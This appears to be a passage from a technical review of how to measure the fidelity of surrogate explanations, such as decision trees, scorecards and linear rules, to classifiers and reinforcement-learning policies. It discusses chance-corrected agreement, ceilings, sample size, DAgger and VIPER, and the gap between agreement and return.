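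Correcting for chance agreement can change conclusions. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), two automatic judges decided whether language models' written reasoning was faithful. They agreed on 56.5% of cases in one group, with a kappa of 0.06, and 50.9% in another, with a kappa of 0.11, so the group with higher raw agreement had the lower kappa.

*AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) reports balanced agreement for explanations of an image classifier. Each explanation is a scorecard for one class, such as "school bus". It awards points for visual parts that cover enough of the image, such as yellow panels or wheels, and accepts the image if the total is high enough. The classifier labels only 64 of more than 4,000 test images "beagle", so a beagle scorecard that rejected every image would have raw agreement above 98% but balanced agreement of 50%. The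 real scorecards averaged 98.4% balanced agreement across twenty randomly chosen classes.

For experts that output a number, the $R^2$ score already includes a baseline of always predicting the expert's average output. *φ-Table* (2025) uses $R^2$ to measure surrogate fidelity for numeric outputs.

### When both sides are usually right

Two deciders can also agree because both are good at the task. If each answers 90% of the same yes-or-no questions correctly, they must agree on at least 80% of them, whatever their methods. Kappa doesn't remove this kind of agreement. The explanation that the wolf classifier uses the animal's face matched the classifier on 92 of 100 photographs. Each assigned the label "wolf" to 50 photographs, so kappa is 0.84.

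Error consistency applies kappa to whether each decider was right, instead of to the answers themselves. Predictions from the face explanation are right about the animal in all 100 photographs, and the classifier is right in 92. They match on 92 photographs, as two unrelated deciders with those success rates would be expected to, so their error consistency is 0. Predictions from the snow explanation are wrong on the same eight photographs as the classifier, so their error consistency with it is 1. The measure requires knowing the correct answers, and only photographs that at least one decider gets wrong can reveal shared mistakes. A decider that is always right scores 0 against any decider that makes mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) extends the measure to use the deciders' probabilities.

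*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) describes a control that does not require correct answers. In distillation, one network, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. The paper compares the student with a second student trained in the same way on an independent teacher. If both students agree with the first teacher equally often, the agreement comes from general competence at the task. The same control would work for surrogates. If a tree fitted to hospital A's network matches hospital B's network as well as the tree fitted to B's does, the agreement shows little about either network in particular.

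### The best score anyone could get

If an expert sometimes answers the same question differently, even a correct explanation may not always agree with it. Suppose a doctor sees each patient description many times and gives the more common answer nine times in ten. An explanation that predicts one answer per description can agree at most 90% of the time, even if it correctly describes how the doctor decides. Asking the doctor everything twice would reveal the inconsistency, but the two sets of answers would match on only 82% of descriptions ($0.9^2+0.1^2$), because both sets include some of the less common answers. Repeat agreement therefore understates the highest agreement an explanation can reach.

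*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) combines a ceiling with a baseline. It defines a model's completeness as its reduction in error compared with a naive rule, divided by the largest reduction possible. For example, if always answering "yes" agrees with the doctor 60% of the time, the explanation agrees 85% of the time, and the best possible explanation would agree 90% of the time, then the explanation reduces the error from 40% to 15%. That is 25 of the 30 percentage points available, so its completeness is 0.83.

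When the expert is a group of people, researchers often estimate the ceiling from how much the members differ. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) predicts each participant's judgements from the group average, which gives an upper estimate of the ceiling if the average includes that participant and a lower estimate if it doesn't. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), the error consistency between pairs of human observers on a visual task averaged 0.49. A model that scored 0.45 against these people would be nearly as close to them as they were to each other. A ceiling based on differences between people isn't right for an explanation of one person, because some of those differences are stable and a good explanation of that person could capture them.

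Agreement can also fall short because of the fitting. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trained networks to imitate teachers of the same design, so an exact copy was possible in principle, but training never produced one and agreement always stayed below 100%.

### How many cases are enough

The second driving explanation agreed with the expert on 92 of 100 situations. If these were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for its true agreement rate would be about 85% to 96%, which includes the 90% that "never brake" scored. Comparing the two explanations on the same situations doesn't clearly show which is better either, because they differ only on the 10 where the second predicts braking, and it is right on 6 of those and wrong on 4. There is much stronger evidence that the second explanation has some information about the driver. It correctly predicted six of the driver's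 ten brakings, while ten random predictions of braking would get only one right on average.

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. If the true rate of disagreement were 1%, a random sample of 300 cases would contain no disagreements about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300}\approx0.05$). Perfect agreement on 300 cases therefore rules out only rates above roughly 1%, at 95% confidence. The limit is looser for rare actions. If the driver brakes in 30 of those 300 cases, an explanation that matches all 30 could still miss nearly one in ten brakings in general.

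Balanced scores depend heavily on the rarer answer for the same reason. Tredowicz and colleagues had 64 test images that the classifier labelled "beagle" and 56 that it labelled "school bus". One image changes the balanced rate by 0.78 percentage points if it was labelled "beagle" and by 0.89 if it was labelled "school bus", which is more than many of the differences between the methods they compare.

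### A tree that imitates a power-grid controller

Exact and top-three agreement can give very different impressions of the same explanation. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) used reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) to train a neural network to run a simulated electricity grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. The network has 219 actions to choose from, and it can relieve a heavily loaded line by changing how equipment is connected inside a substation, which reroutes power.

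The researchers collected states in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit. For each state, they sampled three actions from the probabilities the network assigned to the actions. They fitted a decision tree with at most 100 leaves to these examples. On test states, the tree chose the network's most probable action 78.3% of the time and one of its three most probable actions 99.9% of the time.

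The 78.3% score would justify using the tree to predict the network's preferred action in stressed states, if an error in roughly one case in five is tolerable. The 99.9% score supports only the weaker conclusion that the tree almost never chooses an action the network ranks low. That may be enough for a list of suggestions that an engineer will check, but it doesn't show that the tree and the network would act alike, or that the network's second and third choices are safe.

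Neither figure comes with a baseline, but the results allow a rough estimate. The largest leaf in the displayed upper part of the tree covers 89.6% of the samples and predicts a single action, a reconfiguration of substation 8. If the test states are similar, the tree predicts other actions in only 10.4% of them. Even if all of those predictions match the network's first choice, they account for only 10.4 points of the tree's 78.3% agreement. Always predicting the substation 8 action would therefore match the network's first choice in at least 67.9% of states, and would be among its top three in at least 89.5%. The rest of the tree adds at most 10.4 points to either score.

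Dmitruka and Freivalds also fitted a random forest of 100 trees with more than 190,000 nodes in total, compared with 199 in the single tree. The forest's action matched the network's first choice in only 63.3% of states and one of its top three in 93.8%. They suggest that the random draws caused this result, because the same state could appear in the training data with different actions. The forest may have blended these conflicting actions, while the small tree predicted the most common one.

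The researchers then let each model control the grid for 100 simulated periods of up to three weeks. The tree and the forest each kept it running to the end in 59 periods, compared with 37 for the network. The tree and the forest ran the grid almost equally well despite a 15-point difference in exact agreement, and both did better than the expert they imitated. In Zhou's terms, this result supports using the tree as a replacement for the network but gives little support for using it as an explanation. A score for separate decisions also leaves out how a controller's actions affect which states it meets next.

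Some evidence also suggests that the tree depends on different features from the network. When the researchers shuffled the values of one feature at a time, the network's choices depended most on the load on a particular line, while the tree's depended most on where a particular element was connected. Shuffling tests are hard to interpret when features are correlated, as they are likely to be in a power grid, so this comparison is only suggestive.

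### Which inputs go into the average

An agreement score is an average over the test distribution. If the inputs fall into separate regions, and region $k$ contains a share $w_k$ of them and has an average squared disagreement of $D_k$, the overall disagreement is

$$D=\sum_k w_k D_k.$$

A region with few inputs barely affects the overall agreement score, even if it contains the case someone wants to explain. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Christopher Burger tests how much this matters for surrogates fitted around a single case. The inputs used to build such a surrogate come from the fitting distribution, and those used to score it come from the evaluation distribution. An investigator can choose the two distributions separately, and both should suit the question the explanation is meant to answer.

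Burger trained a network to separate two interlocking crescents of points and picked 50 locations where it was almost undecided, with a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. Around each location, a random generator produced 3,000 nearby points for fitting a simple surrogate and another 4,500 for scoring it. Target-Model Skill then compares the surrogate with a reference predictor $r$:

$$\text{TMS}=1-\frac{D(g,f)}{D(r,f)}.$$

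The reference in this experiment always predicts the network's average probability on the fitting points. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the surrogate does only as well as the reference, and a negative score means it does worse.

| Distance from the explained point | Share of test points | Squared disagreement | Target-Model Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.26 |
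| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.79 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.74 |

Disagreement near the explained point was about twice that across the whole neighbourhood. At the point itself, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average. The overall score of 0.0536 is correct for the points it covers, but more than three-quarters of them lie in the outer region, and a user asking about one case would probably care most about the 4.3% closest to it. Burger chose points where the network's prediction was uncertain, so the contrast may be smaller for ordinary cases. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) had already found that LIME fitted poorly where the class boundary near a case differed from the overall boundary, and proposed measuring agreement only within a chosen radius.

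The generated inputs may also be impossible. In a second experiment, Burger added random noise to five numerical features of census records, and about 73% of the noisy records broke a physical constraint. Most had a negative capital gain or capital loss, which cannot fall below zero. This is predictable because many people have zero for both, and symmetric noise makes each one negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three cases out of four. Preserving the correlations between features didn't help.

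In a later experiment, LIME's generator broke such constraints in only 0.2% of cases, but the six features did not include capital gains or losses. A separate check flagged 36% of the generator's inputs as unusual, compared with 10% of real records. A surrogate can still agree well with the expert on such inputs, but the score then partly measures how the expert treats people who don't exist. This matters little for a stress test but a good deal for explaining a decision about a real applicant.

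In the last experiment, Burger explained a model's predictions for 250 people from the census data, using several ways of sampling similar records. Some samples kept each record whole, while others shuffled the columns, so that one person's age might appear with another's occupation. Squared disagreement on real neighbouring records stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066 across the sampling methods. But shuffling all the columns changed which feature had the largest weight in 20.4% of cases, compared with 8% when Burger drew a new sample of whole records. Agreement therefore gives no reason to prefer one of these explanations over another, even when they give the largest weight to different features.

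The choice of inputs matters just as much for explanations of a whole model. The scorecards of Tredowicz and colleagues reached 98.4% agreement mostly by rejecting random images, which are easy to reject. Only about 20 of 4,000 random images would come from the five classes most similar to a given one. Of the images from those similar classes that the classifier had rejected, the scorecards rejected only 62%, and for beagles only 16%. The scorecards are therefore a good explanation of how the classifier tells beagles from random objects, but not of how it tells them from the most similar classes.

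### Size, coverage and agreement

Restricting an explanation to a smaller region of inputs can make it both simpler and more accurate. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) describe a trade-off between a surrogate's complexity, its fidelity and its coverage, meaning the region of inputs it is meant to describe. In one of their examples, a tree with seven leaves matched a black box on 92% of points across the full range of the data. They argue that a tree of the same size could do at least as well on a smaller region, or that a smaller tree could match the 92%. An explanation of a tiny region can be short and almost perfectly accurate but useless outside it.

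The choice of region can also change the explanation. Poyiadzi and colleagues drew circles of different sizes around one case and fitted a linear surrogate to points sampled from each. One feature had a positive weight in the largest circle, meaning that higher values made the outcome more likely, but a negative weight in the smaller circles. Both weights can be fair summaries of their own regions, but a user who sees only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the feature. The researchers therefore recommend that users look at a range of sizes.

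Individual rules raise the same issue. A rule such as "if the car ahead slows, brake" makes no prediction when the car ahead keeps its speed. Dembinsky and colleagues list works that score a rule by its precision, which is how often the expert does what the rule predicts in the cases the rule covers. A rule that covers three cases can easily reach 100%, so its precision means little unless the investigator also says how many cases it covers.

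How much agreement is lost by simplifying an explanation also depends on the inputs. Tredowicz and colleagues derived their scorecards from a more flexible surrogate that used the same visual parts. On the main test images for the twenty classes, replacing the flexible surrogate with a short scorecard reduced balanced agreement only from 98.9% to 98.4%. On rejected images from the classes most similar to beagles, the flexible surrogate agreed with the classifier 34% of the time and the scorecard 16%.

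## Experts that act over time

Each turn of the wheel by a driving policy changes where the car is a second later, and so what the policy must decide next, whereas a wrong diagnosis of one patient doesn't change which patient comes next in a test set. An investigator can therefore test a surrogate of the policy either by replaying situations the policy encountered and counting how often the surrogate picks the same action, or by letting the surrogate drive and observing what happens. The two tests can give very different results.

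### How one disagreement leads to others

Suppose a surrogate agrees with its expert in 99% of the states that the expert visits. If disagreements are independent from one step to the next, the chance that the surrogate takes the expert's action 100 times in a row is

$$0.99^{100}\approx0.37.$$

If a surrogate has a 99% chance of agreeing with the expert at each step, and disagreements are independent, it will disagree at least once in about 63% of 100-step runs. To have an even chance of completing 1,000 steps without a disagreement, it would need 99.93% agreement per step. Real disagreements may come in clusters. If they occurred at the same overall 1% rate but always came ten at a time, about 90% of 100-step runs would contain none.

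The 99% figure applies only until the surrogate first disagrees with the expert. After that, the car may be closer to the kerb than the expert ever lets it get. A test set of the expert's own states doesn't include such positions, so the score doesn't measure what the surrogate will do there. Another mistake takes the car still further from the tested states. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, describes this compounding divergence, known as covariate shift, as a main source of difficulty in learning by imitation.

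Many disagreements do no harm. In Pong, for example, a paddle that starts moving a moment late can often still reach the ball. A disagreement matters less if the surrogate can recover from it, but an agreement rate counts all disagreements equally.

### DAgger: asking the expert about the imitator's mistakes

The simplest way to imitate an expert is behaviour cloning, which fits a model to a record of the states the expert visited and the actions it took. The record contains no examples of how to recover from mistakes the expert doesn't make. DAgger (dataset aggregation), an algorithm by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, supplies those examples.

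The first round of DAgger is ordinary behaviour cloning. In the second round, the imitator acts and the algorithm records the states the imitator reaches, including those it reaches by mistake. The expert then labels each state with the action it would have taken there. The algorithm adds these labelled states to the earlier data, fits a new imitator to all of it, and repeats the process.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, used several versions of this procedure to produce roughly 40,000 simple policies from neural network experts. On classic control problems and simulated robots, imitators trained with DAgger earned more reward than those trained with behaviour cloning. The researchers think this is probably because DAgger trains an imitator on the states it will actually meet.

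DAgger requires an expert that can label any state, as often as the algorithm needs. A neural network can do this, but a surgeon can't label thousands of invented situations, and a log of past decisions has no labels for new ones. DAgger also uses part of a small tree's limited size for situations that the expert never gets into. This helps a tree that has to act by itself, but it may make the tree a worse summary of what the expert normally does.

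### VIPER: giving more weight to costly decisions

VIPER, the method Bastani and colleagues used to extract their Pong trees, adds information about how much each decision matters. This addresses a weakness in DAgger's guarantee, which limits the reward an imitator loses over $T$ steps to $uT\varepsilon$, apart from a small extra term. Here $\varepsilon$ is the imitator's training error and $u$ is the most reward that one wrong action can lose. If one mistake can end the run, as when a balanced pole falls over, $u$ grows with the length of the run, so the possible loss grows with the square of $T$.

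To measure the cost of a mistake, VIPER uses the expert's estimates of future reward. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then letting the expert continue, and let $V(s)$ be the total expected if the expert chooses the action as well. The weight of a state is

$$c(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a),$$

which is the loss from taking the worst possible action there. When the Pong ball is far away and moving slowly, every action may lead to nearly the same result, so the weight is close to zero. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the weight is large.

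The full procedure has six steps:

1. Run the expert for several games and record each state with the expert's action.
2. Draw a training sample from the records, choosing each state with a probability proportional to $c(s)$.
3. Fit a decision tree to the sample.
4. Let the tree play and record the states it reaches.
5. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states, and add the answers to the records.
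6. Return to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that earns the most reward.

For the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of 10 games each. The smallest VIPER tree with a perfect score had 769 nodes, while the smallest such DAgger tree had 7,967. For a score of 20 out of 21, the smallest VIPER tree had 127 nodes and the smallest DAgger tree had 3,459.

VIPER's trees are probably smaller in part because they can disagree with the expert on choices that hardly affect the score. Someone who wants to predict the expert's movements may still care about those choices.

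A perfect score doesn't guarantee that a tree behaves like its expert either. In the toy version of Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that scored as well as the network in 50 test games. A program that searched for failures then found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the tree moved the paddle back and forth and could miss. The original network didn't have this fault. The researchers corrected the tree by adding a node at the top and proved that the corrected tree never loses. That proof wouldn't apply to the network even if the network and the tree had agreed in every recorded game.

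### A worse imitator that earns more

Bastani and colleagues also constructed a small decision process in which the policy with fewer disagreements gets far less reward. Its size depends on a number $k$. With $k=9$, it is a corridor with positions numbered −9 to 9, and a run lasts at most 30 steps. The player starts at 0. At position −8, the player can go down to a reward of 30. Position 9, the right end, gives a slightly smaller reward, say 29.5, and position −9, the left end, gives none. The run ends one step after the player reaches either end.

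The expert walks left to −8, goes down and collects 30. A simple imitator, "Always left", follows the expert to −8 but continues to −9 and earns nothing. Only one of its ten decisions differs from what the expert would do in the same position. Another, "Always right", walks to position 9 and earns 29.5, even though nine of its ten decisions differ from the expert's, since the expert would turn back at every position before the last.

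The reward lost through each error explains the result. The one mistake made by "always left" loses 30. The first eight mistakes made by "always right" lose nothing, because an expert who took over after any of them would still have time to walk back and collect 30. The ninth, the step from 8 to 9, loses 0.5. Bastani and colleagues prove that such losses, added up along a policy's own path, always equal the difference between its total reward and the expert's.

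VIPER's weights wouldn't solve this problem, because they use the loss from the worst action instead of the loss from the action the imitator takes. In this process, trying to go down where there is no way down ends the run with nothing, so the worst action loses 30 at every position from −8 to 8. "Always right" then has nine errors, each with a weight of 30, and "always left" has one, so the ranking stays the same. The weights help only if the loss from the worst action predicts the loss from the mistakes a tree is likely to make.

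### Which states should count

Bewley argues that agreement with an acting expert is undefined until the investigator chooses the states over which to measure it. The investigator can average agreement over the states the expert visits, the states the imitator visits, or states selected for a reason, such as their effect on reward. The corridor example shows how much this choice matters.

| Policy | Agreement on the expert's states | Agreement on its own states | Agreement at position −8 | Reward |
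|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | yes | 30 |
| Always left | 8 of 9 | 9 of 10 | no | 0 |
| Always right | 0 of 9 | 1 of 10 | no | 29.5 |

"Always left" is clearly a better explanation than "always right". It correctly predicts eight of the expert's nine actions, so the agreement rate ranks the two explanations sensibly. But the rate does not capture the purpose of the walk, which a user could learn about only from the result at position −8.

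Agreement on the expert's states is the natural default for testing an explanation, and Bewley recommends it as such. It measures how well the explanation predicts what the expert will do in situations it normally meets. Agreement on the imitator's states can be misleading, because the imitator's own actions affect which states it is tested on. For example, a driving surrogate might turn into an empty car park at the start and then drive straight ahead. An expert placed in the same car park might also drive straight ahead, so agreement would be high even though the surrogate had avoided all the traffic.

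Selected states are useful when the user has a particular question. Someone investigating how a car handles emergencies should look at emergencies, however rare they are. But the investigator has to explain how they chose the states, since a score on a few selected states can differ greatly from the overall rate.

Bewley also considers comparing how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. A perfect match would mean the two policies are identical. A surrogate simple enough to read will rarely match perfectly, and Bewley points out that a closer match doesn't always improve either agreement or reward.

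### Replacing the expert or interpreting it

An investigator can check each of a classifier's answers against the truth, but there is usually no list of correct actions for an expert that acts over time. Bewley therefore replaces task accuracy with expected return, the average total reward a policy collects over a run. Zhou's conflict between fidelity and accuracy becomes a conflict between agreement with the expert and return. This conflict is harder to notice because a high return looks like evidence that the imitation worked.

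Two policies can earn nearly the same reward and still behave very differently. The "always right" policy earns 98% of the expert's reward while taking the opposite action to the expert at almost every step.

High agreement doesn't guarantee a good return either, and Bewley gives two examples from earlier studies. In one, researchers fitted decision trees to the recorded actions of several driving policies. The largest trees were more than 99.9% accurate on unseen test data, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as effective at avoiding crashes. In the other, researchers fitted a different type of tree to an expert playing a Mario game. The tree's average reward levelled off about 30% below the expert's and didn't improve when the tree doubled in size.

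Rare disagreements may partly explain the driving result. Even at 99.9% agreement, a run of 1,000 independent decisions has only a 37% chance of containing no disagreement. The largest trees may also have fitted details of the expert's usual states that didn't help once the car drifted into other states. Bewley's summary doesn't establish that this was the cause, but it does show that the test score didn't identify the safer trees.

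Bewley applies Zhou's distinction between replacing an expert and interpreting it, using return instead of accuracy. Researchers who want an interpretation should use the surrogate only to study the expert and should not let it act.

Bewley criticises Bastani and colleagues for mixing these aims, saying that they trained trees on the trees' own states and then used them to prove properties of the network. The criticism seems partly mistaken, because Bastani and colleagues present their proofs as results about the trees, which they intend to use as controllers. It would apply to anyone who read the proofs as guarantees about the network, as the failure in toy Pong shows.

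Bewley may also go too far in rejecting return as a test of an interpretation. If a surrogate agrees with the expert almost everywhere but earns very little, then either it is wrong at a few important states or it can't recover from small errors. In the first case, the explanation omits something a user would want to know. Return takes little work to measure, and a low return is a reason to check for such omissions. A high return is much less informative, because a policy can earn a lot without resembling the expert.

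### Studies that measure both

Later researchers have often reported return and agreement together. Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019), in *MoËT*, replaced VIPER's single tree with several trees and a rule that decides which to use in each state. They plotted every surrogate by both measures and kept those that no other surrogate beat on both. On the pole-balancing task, the best surrogates of each kind earned the maximum reward of 200, so they tied on return. VIPER's best tree agreed with the expert 97% of the time, and the best of the new surrogates more than 99% of the time.

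At 97% agreement, a surrogate would choose differently from the expert about six times in a run of 200 steps, and the pole still didn't fall. Many disagreements are therefore harmless in this task. The new surrogate was also easier to read than VIPER's six-level tree. It amounted to one formula that adds weighted values for the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation, then pushes right if the total is above −1 and left otherwise.

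On harder tasks, the opposite can happen, and surrogates with similar agreement can earn very different returns. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, extracted policies from experts that control groups of soldiers in the strategy game StarCraft II. They argued that methods like VIPER optimize reward at the expense of consistency with the expert. Their method therefore subtracts a penalty from a candidate surrogate's reward when evaluating it. The penalty is based on the squared difference between the probabilities that the expert and the surrogate assign to an action. They tried the method with a decision tree and two other kinds of model, one that copies the expert's action in the most similar recorded states and one that separates actions with mathematical boundaries. The table shows their results for battles with eight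 soldiers on each side.

| Surrogate | Agreement with the expert | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger tree | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| VIPER tree | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| Tree with agreement penalty | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| Nearest-neighbour model with penalty | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| Support vector machine with penalty | 76.9% | 78.8% |

Agreement varied by less than three percentage points across the surrogates, while the share of battles won ranged from almost none to more than three-quarters. The surrogate with the highest agreement won fewer than a quarter of its battles. In smaller battles with three soldiers a side, the penalty raised the tree's agreement from about 70% to 89%, and the tree won more often. Agreement and win rate can therefore improve together when the task is simple enough for the surrogate.

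Liu and colleagues also combine the measures into one score, the average of agreement and normalised reward. The five surrogates in the table have such similar agreement that differences in this score would come almost entirely from reward. A reader who saw only the combined score could mistake a surrogate that plays well for one that explains the expert well. The researchers treat two systems as equivalent if the systems produce equivalent runs, and they concede that this leaves out the process behind the actions.

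Researchers may train for agreement without reporting it. In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) fit a linear policy to match the probabilities an expert gives to its actions and to prefer actions with a high advantage, which is the expected gain from an action compared with the expert's usual choice in that state. Unlike DAgger, the method learns from a fixed set of recorded runs. They published a comparison of returns, but not how often the linear policy chose the expert's action.

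Exact agreement can be too strict a test. In one of their experiments, the expert balanced a pole on a cart using 100 numbered actions, and the force on the cart followed a sine wave that rose and fell twice across the range of numbers. Several actions with different numbers therefore pushed the cart with almost the same force. An agreement rate would count a switch between two of them as a miss, even though the cart would move in almost the same way. Adding the advantage term raised the average return in this experiment and made it less variable. On a second task, driving a car out of a valley, matching the expert's probabilities was enough.

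Their main example is an expert that trades a financial asset. The linear policy learned to buy when the best current offers to buy covered a larger quantity than the best offers to sell, and to bet on a fall when the reverse was true. It made a profit in a simulation without transaction costs, and the researchers present the rule as an insight into the expert. But a standard measure of feature importance indicated that the expert used most of its many inputs. That measure may have been misleading, or the rule may trade well but leave out much of what the expert does. Comparing the actions of the two, rather than their profits, would help to decide between these possibilities.

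### SILVER and ReShap

Agreement and return conflict especially clearly in two recent studies by overlapping teams. Both start from SILVER, which uses SHAP values to find where an expert changes from one action to another. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended it to video games with up to 18 actions. They grouped states with similar SHAP values, found a state on the boundary between each pair of groups, and asked the expert which action it would take there. For Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, this gave 36 labelled states for fitting a surrogate.

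One of Qian and Zhao's surrogates for a Ms. Pac-Man expert agreed with the expert 82.9% of the time but played badly. In the game Road Runner, a decision tree agreed with its expert only 54.7% of the time but scored higher than the expert.

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted their surrogates to all the states the expert visited in 1,000 runs of each game, instead of selecting boundary states. Agreement and return still conflicted. For one expert in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft gently, the decision tree agreed with the expert in 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of the expert's return. A logistic regression, which computes a weighted score for each action and picks the highest, agreed in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of the expert's return.

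Because of results like this, Qian and colleagues treat return as their main measure and agreement as a secondary one. That is reasonable for choosing a policy to land the spacecraft. For explaining the expert, agreement should be the main measure, since the tree predicts the expert's action more often than the regression does. The tree's low return is still a reason to find out which landings it gets wrong.

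Some of the experts in the study also show why agreement needs a baseline. One Ms. Pac-Man expert took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so the extracted tree was a single leaf that matched it perfectly. The researchers rightly disregard this result.

Both studies also tested people, 30 in the first and 50 in the second. Participants saw a decision tree and several game states described by numbered features, and had to work out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded their answers and response times, then asked how much they trusted the tree. An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree's output, even if the expert would have chosen a different action.

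The test therefore measures whether people can follow the tree, but predicting the expert also requires the tree to match the expert. If people read a tree correctly 90% of the time and the tree matches the expert 80% of the time, both will happen in only about 72% of cases, assuming the two kinds of error are unrelated. Following the tree also required little understanding of the game, because the features were unnamed neural network outputs with no clear meaning.

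Participants in the second study may also have been reading the earlier study's tree. The four questions they answered list values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, the features tested in the earlier study's example. The example from the new tree tests features 13, 7 and 11 against thresholds of about 1 to 20. If participants were reading the older tree, their answers provide little evidence about the new surrogates.

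### When the surrogate does better than the expert

Several surrogates in these studies outperformed the experts they imitated. In Lunar Lander, the expert used by Vasic and colleagues earned an average of 190.9, while the best VIPER tree earned about 215 and the best new surrogate more than 260. The small tree that Dmitruka and Freivalds extracted from their power-grid controller kept the grid running to the end more often than the controller did.

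A surrogate that took the expert's action in every state it reached would get the same return on average, so one that reliably gets a higher return must depart from the expert somewhere. A result proved by Bastani and colleagues implies that the losses in value from these departures must then sum to less than zero. In at least some states, therefore, taking the surrogate's action and then following the expert is worth more than taking the expert's own action. The expert makes mistakes in those states, and the surrogate wrongly predicts that it will avoid them.

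Zhou's objection to rules that are more accurate than their network also applies to an explanation that earns a higher return than its expert. However, the size of the improvement doesn't indicate how many of the expert's mistakes the explanation leaves out, because correcting one serious error can raise the return more than correcting a hundred small ones.

Before drawing this conclusion, an investigator should check that the improvement is real. Vasic and colleagues trained many surrogates and selected the best, so some of those selected may have been lucky. When they ran the selected surrogates again, most of those that had led in Lunar Lander still did. The expert also had room for improvement, since it earned slightly less than 200, the return that Kohler and colleagues list as the point at which researchers consider the game solved.

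Randomness in the expert can also let a surrogate outperform it without making the surrogate a poor explanation. An expert might brake at a red light 95% of the time and accelerate by chance the other 5%. A surrogate that always brakes will have fewer accidents, and it will also predict any single decision as well as possible. It describes what the expert usually does and omits only the lapses. A user who needs to know about those lapses would have to ask for the probability of each action as well as the most likely one.

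An investigator can find out which of these explanations applies by running the expert, recording the states where the surrogate would have acted differently, and sorting them by how much reward the expert's choice lost. If most of the loss comes from a few kinds of state, such as landings with a strong sideways drift, a user can read them alongside the surrogate as a list of the expert's known weaknesses.

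## How an explanation can agree and still give the wrong reasons

Suppose a bank's lending program considers only income and approves everyone who earns at least 30,000 a year. Two people who can't see inside the program try to explain its decisions. One says it approves applicants who have a savings account, and the other says it approves those who earn at least 32,000.

In a test on 100 applicants, 95 either meet the program's income threshold and have a savings account, or fall below it and have none, so the savings explanation agrees with the program 95% of the time. Eight applicants earn between 30,000 and 32,000, so the income explanation agrees only 92% of the time. An investigator who relied on the agreement rate would choose the savings explanation, which uses the wrong feature, over the income explanation, which uses the right feature with a slightly wrong threshold.

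If the investigator reverses the savings entry in every application and leaves the incomes unchanged, the program's decisions stay the same, but the predictions from the savings explanation all flip.

| Explanation | Agreement on the original applications | Agreement after reversing every savings entry |
|---|---|---|
| Approves people with savings accounts | 95% | 5% |
| Approves people who earn at least 32,000 | 92% | 92% |

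The original test couldn't reveal this difference because savings and income nearly always went together. More generally, if two explanations $g_1$ and $g_2$ of the same expert have agreement rates $A_1$ and $A_2$ on the same test distribution, then

$$|A_1-A_2|\le\Pr\bigl(g_1(x)\neq g_2(x)\bigr).$$

When the two explanations predict the same action, both match the expert or both miss, so only cases where they predict different actions can make their scores differ. Even the exact income rule would score only five points higher than the savings explanation. If savings and income always went together in the population, both explanations would score 100%, and testing more applicants from it wouldn't separate them. Separating them would require an applicant the population doesn't contain, such as a well-paid person without savings. For the same reason, an explanation can agree closely with an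 expert while hiding that the expert relies on a sensitive feature such as race.

### Formulas that predict clinicians' judgements

Psychologists encountered this problem when they began to describe expert judgement with formulas. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Hoffman (1960) gave judges the same numerical measures, such as test scores, for each of many people and asked them to rate each person. Hoffman then used regression to find the weighted sum of those measures that most closely matched each judge's ratings.

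Two of the judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information. The formula's predictions correlated 0.948 with Judge 15's ratings and 0.829 with Judge 18's. Both judges rated the same people again several days later. Judge 15's two sets of ratings correlated 0.876, and Judge 18's correlated 0.836. The formula matched Judge 15's ratings more closely than the judge's own second ratings did. For Judge 18, the formula left about 18% of the variation in the ratings unexplained, even after Hoffman allowed for the judge's inconsistency.

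Hoffman considered such a formula a description of the judge's mental process, but only in a limited sense. The "process" in this sense is whatever mathematical relationship connects the information to the judgement. Even perfect predictions wouldn't show that anyone had discovered how the judge thinks, because different formulas can give the same predictions. For example, if $X$ and $Y$ are positive, then

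$$X+Y=\sqrt{X^2+Y^2+2XY}.$$

A judge's ratings can't show whether the judge adds two numbers or follows the longer calculation on the right.

Hoffman called this kind of description "paramorphic", a word borrowed from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, CaCO₃, but different crystal structures. When aragonite turns into calcite, mineralogists call the result a paramorph. The chemical formula is useful for predicting some of the minerals' properties, but it leaves out the structure that distinguishes them. Similarly, a formula can correctly predict a judge's judgements without showing how the judge reached them.

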